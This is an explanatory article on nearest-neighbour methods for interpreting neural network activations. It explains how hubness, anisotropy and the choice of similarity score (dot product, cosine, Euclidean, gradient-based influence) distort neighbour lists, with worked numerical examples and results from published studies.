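# Hubness and anisotropy in nearest-neighbour explanations of neural network activations

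## How nearest-neighbour explanations work and what can go wrong

A nearest-neighbour explanation describes an internal state of a neural network by listing the labelled items whose vectors lie closest to it. The state is itself a vector, a row of numbers with no evident meaning. To interpret it, a researcher searches a collection of vectors whose meanings are already known, such as one for each word in the vocabulary, and reads the labels of the closest matches. If the labels are "ship", "sail" and "harbour", the state presumably has to do with seafaring. The method requires a search but no training, so it takes less computation than many other tools in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks.

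Two properties of high-dimensional data can spoil such lists. Hubness means that a few vectors are neighbours of a great many others. Anisotropy means that the vectors are concentrated in some directions, with very few in others.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix is a table with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for every token it reads. Suppose each row has only two numbers and the row for "furry" is (1, 2). This vector, called the embedding, then passes through the layers, which are stacked blocks of computation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as a sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where, leaving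 aside some rescaling, the vector after any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. If the first layer adds (2, 2), the vector for "furry" becomes (3, 4).

That vector is an activation, the list of numbers a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Part of what a layer adds comes from other positions in the text, so an activation can carry information about the whole passage up to that point as well as about its own token. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers each, and a text of 20 tokens going through 32 layers produces 640 activations.

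The unembedding matrix, at the end of the model, is a second table with one row per token. The model takes the dot product of the last activation with each row, and the higher the result, the more probability it gives that token as the next one. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens could have the rows (6, 8) for "cat", (4, 3) for "dog" and (20, 0) for "the".

### Three ways to score closeness

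The **dot product** multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. For the activation (3, 4) and "cat", it is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The unembedding step uses the dot product, which grows with the vectors' lengths and with how closely their directions agree.

**Cosine similarity** divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so only the angle between them matters. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The activation has length 5 and "cat" has length 10, so their cosine similarity is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1.

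**Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance between two points, so a smaller value means they are closer. The distance from (3, 4) to (6, 8) is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| Token | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" (6, 8) | 50 | **1.00** | 5.0 |
| "dog" (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | **1.4** |
| "the" (20, 0) | **60** | 0.60 | 17.5 |

The three functions pick three different nearest neighbours for the same activation. "The" comes first by dot product because its vector is long, and "dog" comes first by distance because its vector happens to be about as short as the activation. However, if every vector is first scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) point out in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that cosine and normalised Euclidean distance therefore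 rank neighbours identically.

### The common scheme

The activation to be explained is the query. The labelled vectors among which one looks for its neighbours form the reference set. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, observe that several methods with different names share one procedure:

1. Score the query against every vector in the reference set, using one similarity function.
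2. Keep the k vectors with the best scores. Typical values of k are 5 and 10.
3. Return the labels of those k vectors as the description of the query.

With cosine similarity and k = 1, the toy activation above gets the description "cat".

Methods differ most in their reference set. The simplest choice is the model's own vocabulary, where the reference vectors are the rows of the embedding or unembedding matrix and the labels are the tokens. The logit lens uses this set when it multiplies an activation by the unembedding matrix and lists the top tokens. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses the vocabulary, in a test on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each fine-tuned to give clues about one hidden word without ever using it. For each region of activations that appears only after the fine-tuning, the test ranks all vocabulary tokens by the cosine between their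 embedding vectors and the region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the hidden word among its top four tokens, and in 12 the word came first.

A reference set can also consist of activations that the same network produced on other texts, each labelled with the passage it came from, as in LatentLens (Krojer and colleagues). In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) store 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, with a window of text around each activation, and let a language-model agent search them. They tested this on 20 models of the same hidden-word type. With a single search, the agent named the hidden word, or something closely related to it, for 73% of the prompts. A language model trained specifically to answer questions about activations reached 80%.

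A third kind of reference set consists of training examples. This is the oldest of the ideas, going back to 1951, when Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed classifying a new item by the nearest items whose class is already known. To explain why an image classifier calls a photograph a heron, one can show the user the training photographs whose activations are nearest to the new photograph's. If they are all pictures of reeds, the classifier may have been relying on the background.

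### What the scheme assumes

Nearest-neighbour explanations rely on the assumption that nearby vectors represent similar things in the network. How well this holds depends on which vectors are compared. The dot product between a final-layer activation and an unembedding row has a meaning fixed by the network, because training has shaped both vectors so that their dot product yields good predictions. Nielsen and colleagues note that, apart from attention, this is the only comparison between representations that a language model makes. It is researchers who choose to measure the distance between two activations from different texts, or between two vocabulary vectors. Training a model to predict tokens does not directly require the angle between two activations to be small when their texts are about the same thing and large when they are not.

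The hidden-word results suggest that the assumption often holds well enough to be useful. Even then, it supports only a limited conclusion. Barez and colleagues stress that tokens decoded with the logit lens show at most what information can be recovered from an activation, not whether the network uses it.

### An invented case that fails twice

Imagine a network whose activations each contain eleven numbers. The first is always 7. Each of the other ten stands for a subject (sailing, baking, chess, tax law, opera, malaria, bridges, football, beekeeping, ancient Rome) and is 1 if the text is about that subject and 0 if not. A text about sailing gives (7, 1, 0, …, 0).

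The reference set contains eleven vocabulary vectors. Ten belong to subject words such as "ship", "oven" and "pawn", and each has a 1 in the first coordinate and in the coordinate for its subject. The eleventh belongs to the token "current" and has a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros everywhere else.

When the tokens are ranked by cosine for the sailing text, "current" comes first with a score of 7 / √50 = 0.99. "Ship" scores 8 / (√50 × √2) = 0.80, and the nine other subject words score 0.70. The arithmetic is the same for the other nine texts, so "current" also comes first for baking, chess, tax law and the rest. Ten texts with nothing in common therefore get the same description, which is plainly wrong for nine of them.

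The second failure appears when the reference set consists of activations of other texts. In this example, two texts on the same subject have a cosine of 1.00, and any two on different subjects, such as the sailing and tax-law texts, have a cosine of 49 / 50 = 0.98. The neighbours are still in the correct order here, but a reader could mistake 0.98 for a sign that the two texts are closely related. In the first failure, by contrast, the list itself contains a wrong entry, "current".

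The other two functions would both have ranked "ship" just ahead of "current", with dot products of 8 against 7 and Euclidean distances of 6.00 against 6.08. Both would have ranked "current" first if its vector had been twice as long.

"Current" is a **hub**, a reference vector that appears in the neighbour lists of far more queries than the average reference vector. The shared 7 is a case of **anisotropy**, the uneven use of directions by a set of vectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes anisotropy with the usual picture of a narrow cone, in which the vectors all point roughly the same way from the origin, so any two look close by default. The shared 7 causes both failures in the invented network, but real data can show either property without the other.

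Both numbers in the example are plausible. Holmström and colleagues measured the average cosine between random pairs of activations in multilingual and English language models. Among the six models they present as representative, it ranges from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also reports average cosines above 0.90 for pairs of unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

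Hubs can also be extreme, though how extreme varies a good deal between models. Nielsen and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours of every vocabulary vector among the other vocabulary vectors, then counted how many lists each vector appeared in (its k-occurrence). With neighbours ranked in the same order as cosine similarity would give, one vector in OPT-6.7B appeared in 17,868 lists, while the most frequent vector in OLMo-7B appeared in 153.

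### Why a reader does not notice

Someone who studies only the sailing text and sees the list "current" 0.99, "ship" 0.80 would see nothing wrong. Ships sail in currents, so the two entries seem to support each other, and both scores are high. To find the fault, this reader would need to compare the list with those for chess and beekeeping and notice that "current" comes first in all three. A neighbour list doesn't show how often its entries appear in other lists. It also doesn't give the average cosine for unrelated pairs, which the reader needs to judge whether a cosine of 0.98 is unusually high.

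Some hubs are easy to recognise because nobody would mistake them for the meaning of an activation. When Nielsen and colleagues looked at the vocabulary vectors with the highest counts, they mostly found long runs of spaces, control characters and, in OPT, a padding marker and a made-up placeholder word. Balasubramanian and Feizi instruct their agent to filter out punctuation and filler tokens, which otherwise usually take up most of the list. They also correct for a direction common to all activations, because the search otherwise returns generic neighbours. These are harder to spot than a stray bracket, since a vague label can fit almost any query.

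Junk labels are also a less reliable sign of hubs when the labels are passages of text. Nielsen and colleagues used collections of 50,000 short passages each, drawn from books, Wikipedia and a general text corpus, so many of the hubs read like ordinary prose. In Pythia-6.9B, one such hub is a fragment of a scholarly text about packing boxes into bins. It is among the ten nearest neighbours of a passage about a former communication student at a university in Rio, and of another about people evicted from land that went to the church. Someone who saw only one of those lists, where the other nine neighbours were better, could easily dismiss the hub as noise or persuade themselves that it was related.

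In Fix and Hodges's classifier, this fault would show up in ordinary testing. Users hold back some items whose class they know, and accuracy on those items falls if one training example keeps attracting items of every class. An explanation of an activation usually can't be checked this way, because the researcher doesn't already know what the activation represents. The hidden-word models are an exception because their makers deliberately built them with a known answer.

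## Choosing what to search and how to score similarity

Building a nearest-neighbour explanation requires choosing which labelled vectors to include and how to score them. These choices largely determine which vectors can become hubs and how much a shared direction can inflate the scores.

### Embeddings, unembeddings and activations

The embedding matrix is the most convenient reference set because it comes with the model. But it has only one row per token, so "current" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about electricity. Krojer and colleagues use the name EmbeddingLens for searching this matrix by cosine similarity.

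The logit lens searches the unembedding matrix instead. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, treat it as a special case of a general formula:

logits = U · norm(A h + b)

Here h is the activation, U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. Some lenses learn the matrix A and the vector b from data. In the logit lens, A leaves the activation unchanged and b is zero, so each logit is the dot product of the rescaled activation with one row of U. Turning the logits into probabilities doesn't change their order, so the top ten tokens of the logit lens are the ten nearest neighbours of the rescaled activation by dot product.

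At the last layer, the logit lens computes exactly what the model computes. Using it at earlier layers assumes that the activation is already in the form the last layer will produce, which is often untrue. It also tends to show what comes next in the text, which isn't always what the activation is about. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, an image has words printed on it, and the logit lens returns "potato" at a patch where their own method returns "couch".

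The tuned lens tries to fix the first problem by learning an A and a b for each layer, so that the result matches the model's final prediction. This training used to require too many computing resources for very large models. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced the requirements enough to fit 482 lenses to a model with 70 billion parameters. However, because the target is the final prediction, a trained lens can show the eventual output and miss what the activation represents at its own layer.

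Activations of real text avoid both difficulties. They come from inside the network, and a word can have a different vector in each context.

### LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens, which searches activations of this kind, for vision-language models. These models take images as well as text. A vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, a small connector network maps that vector into a language model's embedding space, and the language model processes it alongside ordinary tokens. These "visual tokens" don't correspond to words in the vocabulary, so what they represent is an open question.

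The method works as follows:

1. Run 2.99 million captions through the language model. They come from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of parts of images, such as "the door of a pickup truck".
2. Store the activations of the caption tokens at eight layers, keeping at most 20 contexts per vocabulary token at each layer.
3. Compare a visual token with the stored activations from all eight layers by cosine similarity, and return the captions that belong to the best matches, with the matching word marked.

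The team tested this on 15 vision-language models. They made nine by joining each of three language models to each of three vision encoders and training only the connector. The other six were existing models. They counted a visual token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one of its top five words to be related to the image. On average over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens.

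The results behind these averages varied widely between models. With EmbeddingLens, 34–62% of tokens were interpretable in the models built on OLMo-7B, but less than 20% were in those built on Qwen2-7B. With the logit lens, the share was below 25% at early layers in all nine of the team's own models, then reached 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. With LatentLens, it was mostly between 60% and 85% in those nine models, but only 33–35% in two of the larger off-the-shelf models.

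Training the lens did not close the gap. Krojer and colleagues fitted tuned lenses to four of their models and found a small gain in one and losses in the other three:

| Lens | OLMo-7B with CLIP | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Tuned lens | 25.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| LatentLens | 72.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 62.3% |

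This is good evidence that LatentLens gives more usable labels for images. It is weaker evidence that activations are better reference vectors than vocabulary rows, because the methods also search different sets of words. LatentLens can only return words that people used to describe pictures, while the vocabulary methods search every token, including fragments of program code. For one patch, the logit lens returned "classpath" where LatentLens returned "a woman in a tan blazer". Running EmbeddingLens on only the words in the captions would separate the effect of the reference vectors from the effect of the word set.

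The corpus-size ablation is another reason to be cautious about the 68%. The team repeated the test with random subsets of the stored activations, on three models at four layers. They found that 71.6% of visual tokens were interpretable with the full set, 72.5% with a tenth of it, 67.3% with a hundredth and 58.4% with a thousandth. The stored activations cover 26,862 different tokens, so the cap of 20 allows at most about 4.3 million vectors over eight layers. A thousandth of that is 4,300, too few to contain a precise match for every patch. Krojer and colleagues conclude that a smaller corpus makes the descriptions less precise without changing whether a token is interpretable. This result also means that a fairly loose match is enough to count, so a hub with a vague label such as "background" could pass too.

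When Krojer and colleagues searched all the layers together, they found that visual tokens entering the language model were, unexpectedly, most similar to text activations from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. They think the vision encoder has already done much of the processing by then, and they found that visual tokens change little on their way through the language model. In one combination (Qwen2-7B with SigLIP), however, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text from layer 16. The result would look much the same if the vectors of that layer were hubs. The team found no systematic sign that a few outlying coordinates dominate the cosine, but ruling out hubs would require counting how often each stored vector comes up as a neighbour. They also recall that, in early experiments with EmbeddingLens, uninterpretable tokens often had the same nearest neighbours, as one would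 expect if the embedding matrix contained hubs.

### Caps and duplicates

A label with many vectors has an advantage in any nearest-neighbour search, since only its best match has to be close. Suppose "white" occurs 200,000 times in the captions and "belfry" 12 times. Without a cap, "white" would have 200,000 chances of a good match with each query, and "belfry" would have 12. The cap of 20 vectors per word reduces the chances for "white" to 20.

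Krojer and colleagues cap the stored contexts for a common word at a random 20, so the best one may be missing. To check this on 20 visual tokens, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the retrieved captions and kept the versions with the highest cosine. The best match improved for 17 of the 20 tokens, and for seven, a word that had not been first moved into first place. The order of the labels therefore depends partly on which contexts were stored.

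A cap on stored vectors also doesn't stop one word from filling a list. With 20 vectors per token and lists of five, the same word can take all five places. If the list is meant to show several aspects of an activation, it helps to return only the best match for each word.

Duplicates make the crowding worse. Krojer and colleagues removed repeated captions, leaving 2,991,848, but repeated vectors remain. In a left-to-right language model like this one, an activation depends only on its token and the tokens before it, so the captions "a white cat" and "a white dog" produce identical activations for "a" and for "white". If five of the 20 vectors stored for "white" are copies of this activation, they are equally similar to any given query, and whenever one of them is the closest match, the five fill a list of five. If the duplicated vector is a hub, a hub count will also include it five times.

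Searching several layers adds near-duplicates to the results, because the same word in the same caption can appear once for each layer. In one of the randomly chosen examples from the LatentLens appendix, a caption about controls on a centre console ranks both first and third, so those two entries give the reader only one piece of evidence.

### How the score treats length

A dot product favours long reference vectors, so a vector may not be its own nearest neighbour. For example, if the query is (4, 3) and the reference vectors are "anchor" at (4, 3) and "of" at (0, 10), the cosine is 1 for "anchor" and 0.6 for "of". But the dot product is 25 for "anchor" and 30 for "of", so "of" ranks first.

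With the dot product, a reference vector's length can change the ranking, but the query's length can't, because it multiplies every candidate's score equally. A reference vector twice as long as another scores higher whenever its cosine is more than half the other's, so a long vector can become a hub because of its length alone. If queries pointed in all directions between the two axes equally often, "of" would come first for 30% of them by cosine and for 67% by dot product.

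Ranking by Euclidean distance depends on the query's length. The squared distance is the squared length of the query plus the squared length of the reference vector, minus twice their dot product. If the query is much longer than the reference vectors, the dot product determines the order, which again favours long vectors. If the query is very short, the shortest reference vectors rank first. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes both effects and gives the same order as cosine similarity.

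Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens often have norms 10 to 100 times those of text tokens, with some above 100,000. They ranked neighbours by cosine similarity. Plain Euclidean distance would have given rankings close to those of a dot product.

### Training examples as the reference set

Researchers have compared similarity scores most thoroughly for explanations that point to training examples. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) compared a new input's activations at each layer of a classifier with those of the training data to find its nearest neighbours. They took agreement between the neighbours' labels and the prediction as support from the training data, and disagreement as a reason for the user to doubt the prediction.

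The idea is still in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training texts by their similarity to an input in the model's own representation. It claims only that the model represents these texts and the input similarly, not that the texts caused the output. It says the scores reflect the model's actual representation by construction, because the vectors come from the part of the model that feeds into the prediction. This is true of the vectors, but the researcher still chooses the similarity function.

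Comparing **gradients** can get closer to causes. A network's loss measures how wrong its prediction is on an example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A small training step of size ε moves the parameters against the gradient for a training example. This lowers the loss on a new example by about ε times the dot product of the two examples' gradients, so the dot product estimates how much one more step on the training example would help with the new one.

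**Influence functions** ask what would happen if the model had trained without a given example. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so the method estimates the effect as

influence = g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

where the two g's are the gradients and H, the Hessian, records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, because parameters can move further there. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the original method is out of reach for large language models, although approximations with compressed gradients now work at 70 billion parameters.

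### What happened when Hanawa and colleagues tested the scores

All of these methods are similarity searches. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied three tests to 14 versions, using two image, two text and two tabular datasets. The classifiers were logistic regression and small neural networks.

The first test checks whether the ranking of training examples changes when a randomly initialised network replaces the trained one. If it doesn't, the explanation has little to do with what the network learned. The second checks whether the top training example has the class that the network predicted. For the third, the researchers merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the input. Showing a frog to explain why a cat was classified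 as "animal" would fail this test.

These are average success rates for eight of the scores:

| Vectors compared | Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations | Dot product | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Last-layer activations | Euclidean distance | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Last-layer activations | Cosine | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Activations of all layers | Cosine | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Gradients | Dot product | 0.70 | 0.40 |
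| Gradients | Cosine | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| Gradients | Influence function | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradients | Relative influence | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend cosine similarity between gradients, which did best on both success rates and passed the randomisation test. They traced the failures of the gradient dot product and of influence functions to vector length. A few training examples had very long gradients, and these repeatedly ranked at the top regardless of the query's class.

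Long gradients usually belong to examples that the network gets wrong. In logistic regression, the length of the gradient is the length of the input times the length of the prediction error. Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and ship. For a cat photograph, it gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the error vector is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), with length 0.024. If another cat photograph is mislabelled "ship" and the classifier gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the error vector is (0.90, 0.05, −0.95), with length 1.31. The mislabelled photograph has a gradient over 50 times as long, and could come first for many queries that have little to do with it.

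Switching from the dot product to cosine often solved the problem, but not always. With influence functions, the rate of same-class matches rose from 0.24 to 1.00 for a neural network trained on news articles. For a small image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, so vector length can't have been the main problem there. Results for the dot product of last-layer activations also varied. It did slightly better than cosine on both text datasets (0.93 against 0.89, and 0.89 against 0.85) but much worse on one of the tabular datasets (0.17 against 0.97).

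Gradient cosine gets a near-perfect score on the same-class test partly because a gradient depends on the label, so the measure already includes class information. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the inputs times the cosine of the error vectors. The second factor can be negative only when the two examples have different labels.

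On the subclass test, where the error vectors alone did no better than chance, the lead over the cosine of activations from all layers is only 0.75 to 0.74. The all-layer cosine failed the randomisation test because its rankings were similar for trained and random networks on some datasets. Last-layer cosine passed, although its rankings for trained and random networks still had a correlation of 0.60 on one tabular dataset. The recommendation is reasonable for small classifiers, but the advantage over activations is smaller than one would expect from the scores of 1.00 and 0.89.

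### Influential for everything

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) had also found, independently, that influence functions kept returning outliers and mislabelled items, often the same ones for very different inputs. When a small network classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian, the most influential training examples were Russian names that it had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Jugai.

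Such an example is a hub, and influence functions correctly rank it highly. They rank training examples by how much each one changes the loss, and an outlier that shifts the whole model changes the loss for a great many inputs. But a user who wants to know why the model classified this name as Russian learns nothing specific to that name from the outlier.

RelatIF therefore compares examples on a different footing. Influence measures the change in the test loss for a small amount of extra weight on a training example, with the same weight for each. An outlier moves the parameters a long way for that weight. RelatIF instead allows each example the same total movement of the parameters, so an outlier gets less weight:

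relative influence = influence / length of H⁻¹ g_train

Influence is the dot product of the test gradient and H⁻¹ g_train, and this formula divides it by the length of H⁻¹ g_train. The length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so the ranking is the same as with the cosine between the two vectors. A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters, and it gave similar results.

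Barshan and colleagues looked up the top training example for each of 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. Influence functions returned only 2,279 different examples, so each was the top example for 4.4 images on average. The two versions of RelatIF returned 8,264 and 8,336. Their examples were also more typical, in that the network gave the correct labels an average probability of more than 0.9, compared with 0.43 for influence functions. For the name Vasyukov, RelatIF's top examples were Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other Russian names ending in "kov".

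In a further experiment, the researchers removed the top training example for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained the model. The loss on the digit rose by 0.0106 when influence functions had chosen the example and by about 0.0085 when RelatIF had, a difference within the margin of error. But the total change in loss across the training set was roughly a tenth as large with RelatIF. Removing the nearest neighbour raised the loss on the digit by 0.0048, so a similar-looking example can matter less to a prediction than one that RelatIF selects.

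### Newer evidence, mostly from language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 also supports limiting the influence of large gradients on similarity scores. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows that RelatIF and gradient cosine give similar rankings under heavy damping. Damping adds a constant to the Hessian to keep its inverse stable, and if the constant is large enough, the curvature hardly matters. For the paper's example image, influence functions again return odd, high-loss pictures, whereas gradient cosine returns similar-looking ones. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a text encoder to imitate rankings by gradient similarity, also uses cosine so that examples with large gradients don't get too much weight.

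*Select or Project* (2026) adapts a minimal test to language models. Each training text has a paraphrase, and the paraphrase's gradient should be closer to the original's than to any other training text's. The test is sensible but easy to pass, because a paraphrase shares nearly everything with its original except the wording.

In a harder test, gradient cosine reflected the type of answer more than the task. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, wrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of four letters, or the structured data format JSON, so that they could compare examples that shared a task but not a format, or a format but not a task. In eight language models, the cosine between different tasks with the same type of answer was about 0.4 after a correction for noise in the gradients,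 compared with about zero for the same questions with different types of answer.

So gradient cosine may select a training example for a multiple-choice question about chemistry only because both answers are single letters. This does not necessarily conflict with the results for classifiers, where the answer is the class, so a score that responds strongly to the answer does well on a test of classes. In a language model, the answer also has a format, and cosine removes differences in the gradients' length but not the similarity that comes from a shared format. Kim and colleagues, who studied only English question answering, object to reading a high cosine as a sign of related content, but they point out that training on examples with the right format often does improve a model.

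Different sources of similarity also lead to different explanations. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal activations, separate embedding models or word overlap, using seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Agreement between these families was low and depended on the task. Even within a family, the methods agreed only moderately on how to rank the training data. A list of "the most relevant training examples" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

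### What speaks for each choice

For an activation at or near the last layer, the logit lens is the obvious choice. It needs no extra data, and the model itself computes these dot products, so a vocabulary row with a large norm that ranks first is a real prediction and should stay first. The reasons for using it are weaker at earlier layers and for questions about content rather than the next word. Embedding rows are worth trying on vectors close to the input, but the results for OLMo and Qwen2 differ so much that one should check them on the model being studied.

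Stored activations give the richest labels and can explain any layer. In tests by Krojer and colleagues, building the reference set took about 13 hours per language model and 26 GB of storage. A search then took 29 milliseconds per image. Keeping 1% of the vectors cuts the storage to about 250 MB and lowers the share of interpretable tokens by roughly four percentage points. The corpus needs to suit the inputs, since labels can only contain what is in it. Nearly half of the neighbours that LatentLens found were nouns, which may partly reflect the captions' emphasis on objects. It is also worth capping the number of vectors per token and removing identical vectors, not just identical texts.

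Cosine similarity is the safer default for comparing activations with one another, because training gives no fixed meaning to the dot product between two activations from different texts. Plain Euclidean distance is safe only when the vectors have similar lengths.

For searching training examples, the cosine similarity of last-layer activations takes little compute, needs no labels and did reasonably well in the tests. Gradient cosine is better if the explanation should reflect what training on an example would do, provided that the match can't be explained by the answer format. Influence functions remain useful for finding mislabelled data, because the goal there is to find examples that affect all predictions.

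Cosine does not prevent hubs, though: it was cosine that put "current" first for all ten texts in the invented network.

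## Why hubs form and how to count them

In the invented network, "current" came first for every text because its vector points in almost the same direction as the average of the ten text vectors. That average is (7, 0.1, …, 0.1), and its cosine is 0.999 with "current" but only 0.72 with "ship". Closeness to an average also explains most hubs in real data, even without a planted generic vector. Some vectors are a little closer to the average than others by chance. This has little effect in three dimensions, but in 300 it can put a vector in hundreds of extra neighbour lists.

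### Distances become nearly equal

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. With three coordinates, one large term can change the total a lot, but with 300, the large and small terms mostly even out. A point's distances to all other points therefore become nearly equal, which is called the **concentration of distances**.

The usual example is Gaussian data, in which every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. In three dimensions, the distance between two random points averages 2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.95. In 300 dimensions, the average is 24.5, but the standard deviation is still about 1.0.

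A search can still rank such distances, but the ranking depends on different factors. For a typical point among 10,000 Gaussian points in three dimensions, the ten nearest neighbours lie within about 0.24, while the average point is 2.2 away, so a point has to be in the same small region to be one of the ten. In 300 dimensions, the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 21.8 away and the average point 24.5. Even the nearest neighbours are far away, so a point that is slightly closer than usual to everything can be among the nearest neighbours of many points.

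### Counts become lopsided

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, gave the first thorough explanation of hubs. They generated 10,000 random points and counted each one's k-occurrence, the number of neighbour lists it appears in, with k = 5. The average count is always k when the points' neighbours are drawn from the same set. Here, 10,000 lists of five contain 50,000 entries, an average of five per point. If some points appear in many lists, others must appear in few or none.

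The researchers summarised the counts by their skewness:

k-skewness = average of (count − mean count)³ / (standard deviation of the counts)³

A value of 0 means that the counts are balanced around their mean. A large positive value means that most are low and a few are very high. With Euclidean distance, the skewness grew quickly with the number of dimensions:

| Data | Dimensions | k-skewness | Correlation between count and distance from the mean |
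|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Uniform | 20 | 1.54 | −0.80 |
| Uniform | 100 | 5.45 | −0.87 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, a point's distance from the mean of the data barely predicts its count, but in 20 or more dimensions, the points with high counts are mostly those close to the mean.

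Geometry also limits the size of hubs in low-dimensional space. A point on a line can be the single nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side. The limit is five in a plane and 11 in three dimensions. It then grows exponentially with dimension, so in 100 dimensions one point can be the nearest neighbour of thousands of others.

To explain why points near the centre become hubs, Radovanović and colleagues compared two points in Gaussian data, one at a typical distance from the centre and the other two standard deviations closer. The closer point has a smaller average distance to the rest of the data in any number of dimensions. They proved that the gap between the two averages keeps widening beyond some number of dimensions. The gap is about 0.6 in three dimensions and 1.0 in 300, while the spread of the distances hardly changes.

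The proof concerns average distances, and the step from these to the counts was left for later work. *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces* (Angiulli, 2018) derives a formula for a point's k-occurrence in a large but finite number of dimensions. For Gaussian data, a rougher calculation is enough to show the size of the effect.

### A worked case with 300 dimensions

Suppose that 10,000 Gaussian points in 300 dimensions search for their ten nearest neighbours among themselves. The average count is 10. The squared distance between a query x and a reference vector z is

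|x|² + |z|² − 2 x·z

where |x| is the length of x. The term |x|² is the same for every reference vector, so the ranking depends only on |z|² − 2 x·z, and lower values rank first. The first part of this score belongs to the reference vector alone. It gives a short vector the same head start with every query. Only the second part depends on how well the two vectors match.

To find the score that a vector needs to get onto a list:

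1. |z|² is a sum of 300 squared draws, with mean 300 and standard deviation √600 = 24.5.
2. For a query with a typical squared length of 300, x·z has mean 0 and variance 300. The term 2 x·z therefore has a standard deviation of 2√300 = 34.6.
3. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 600 + 1,200 = 1,800. The scores have mean 300 and standard deviation 42.4.
4. Ten out of 10,000 is 0.1%. In a normal distribution, the lowest 0.1% begins 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, at 300 − 131 = 169.

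Now take one reference vector and let the queries vary. Its squared length is fixed, and 2 x·z has a standard deviation of 2|z|. A vector of typical length starts at 300 and needs 2 x·z to be at least 131 to reach the cut-off. A shorter vector needs less:

| Squared length of z | 2 x·z needed | In standard deviations | Probability | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (average) | 131 | 3.78 | 0.00008 | 0.8 |
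| 251 (two standard deviations below) | 82 | 2.59 | 0.0048 | 48 |
| 227 (three below) | 58 | 1.91 | 0.028 | 280 |

The vector in the last row is only 13% shorter than a typical one, yet it appears in about 350 times as many lists. It has only ten neighbours, so at least 270 of the 280 vectors that list it are not in its own list. *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2018) describes several corrections that work by repairing this asymmetry. A vector whose squared length is two standard deviations above average has an expected count below 0.05, so it is almost certain to be an antihub, a vector that appears in no list or almost none.

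The calculation gives every query the same length and the same cut-off, and it treats the scores as normally distributed. The last assumption causes the largest error, because the true distribution has a thinner lower tail, which puts the cut-off nearer 176 than 169. With that cut-off, the three expected counts rise to about 1.8, 94 and 480. Averaged over vectors of all lengths, the rough calculation also gives only about 6 appearances per vector, when the average must be 10. It gets the pattern right but understates all three counts.

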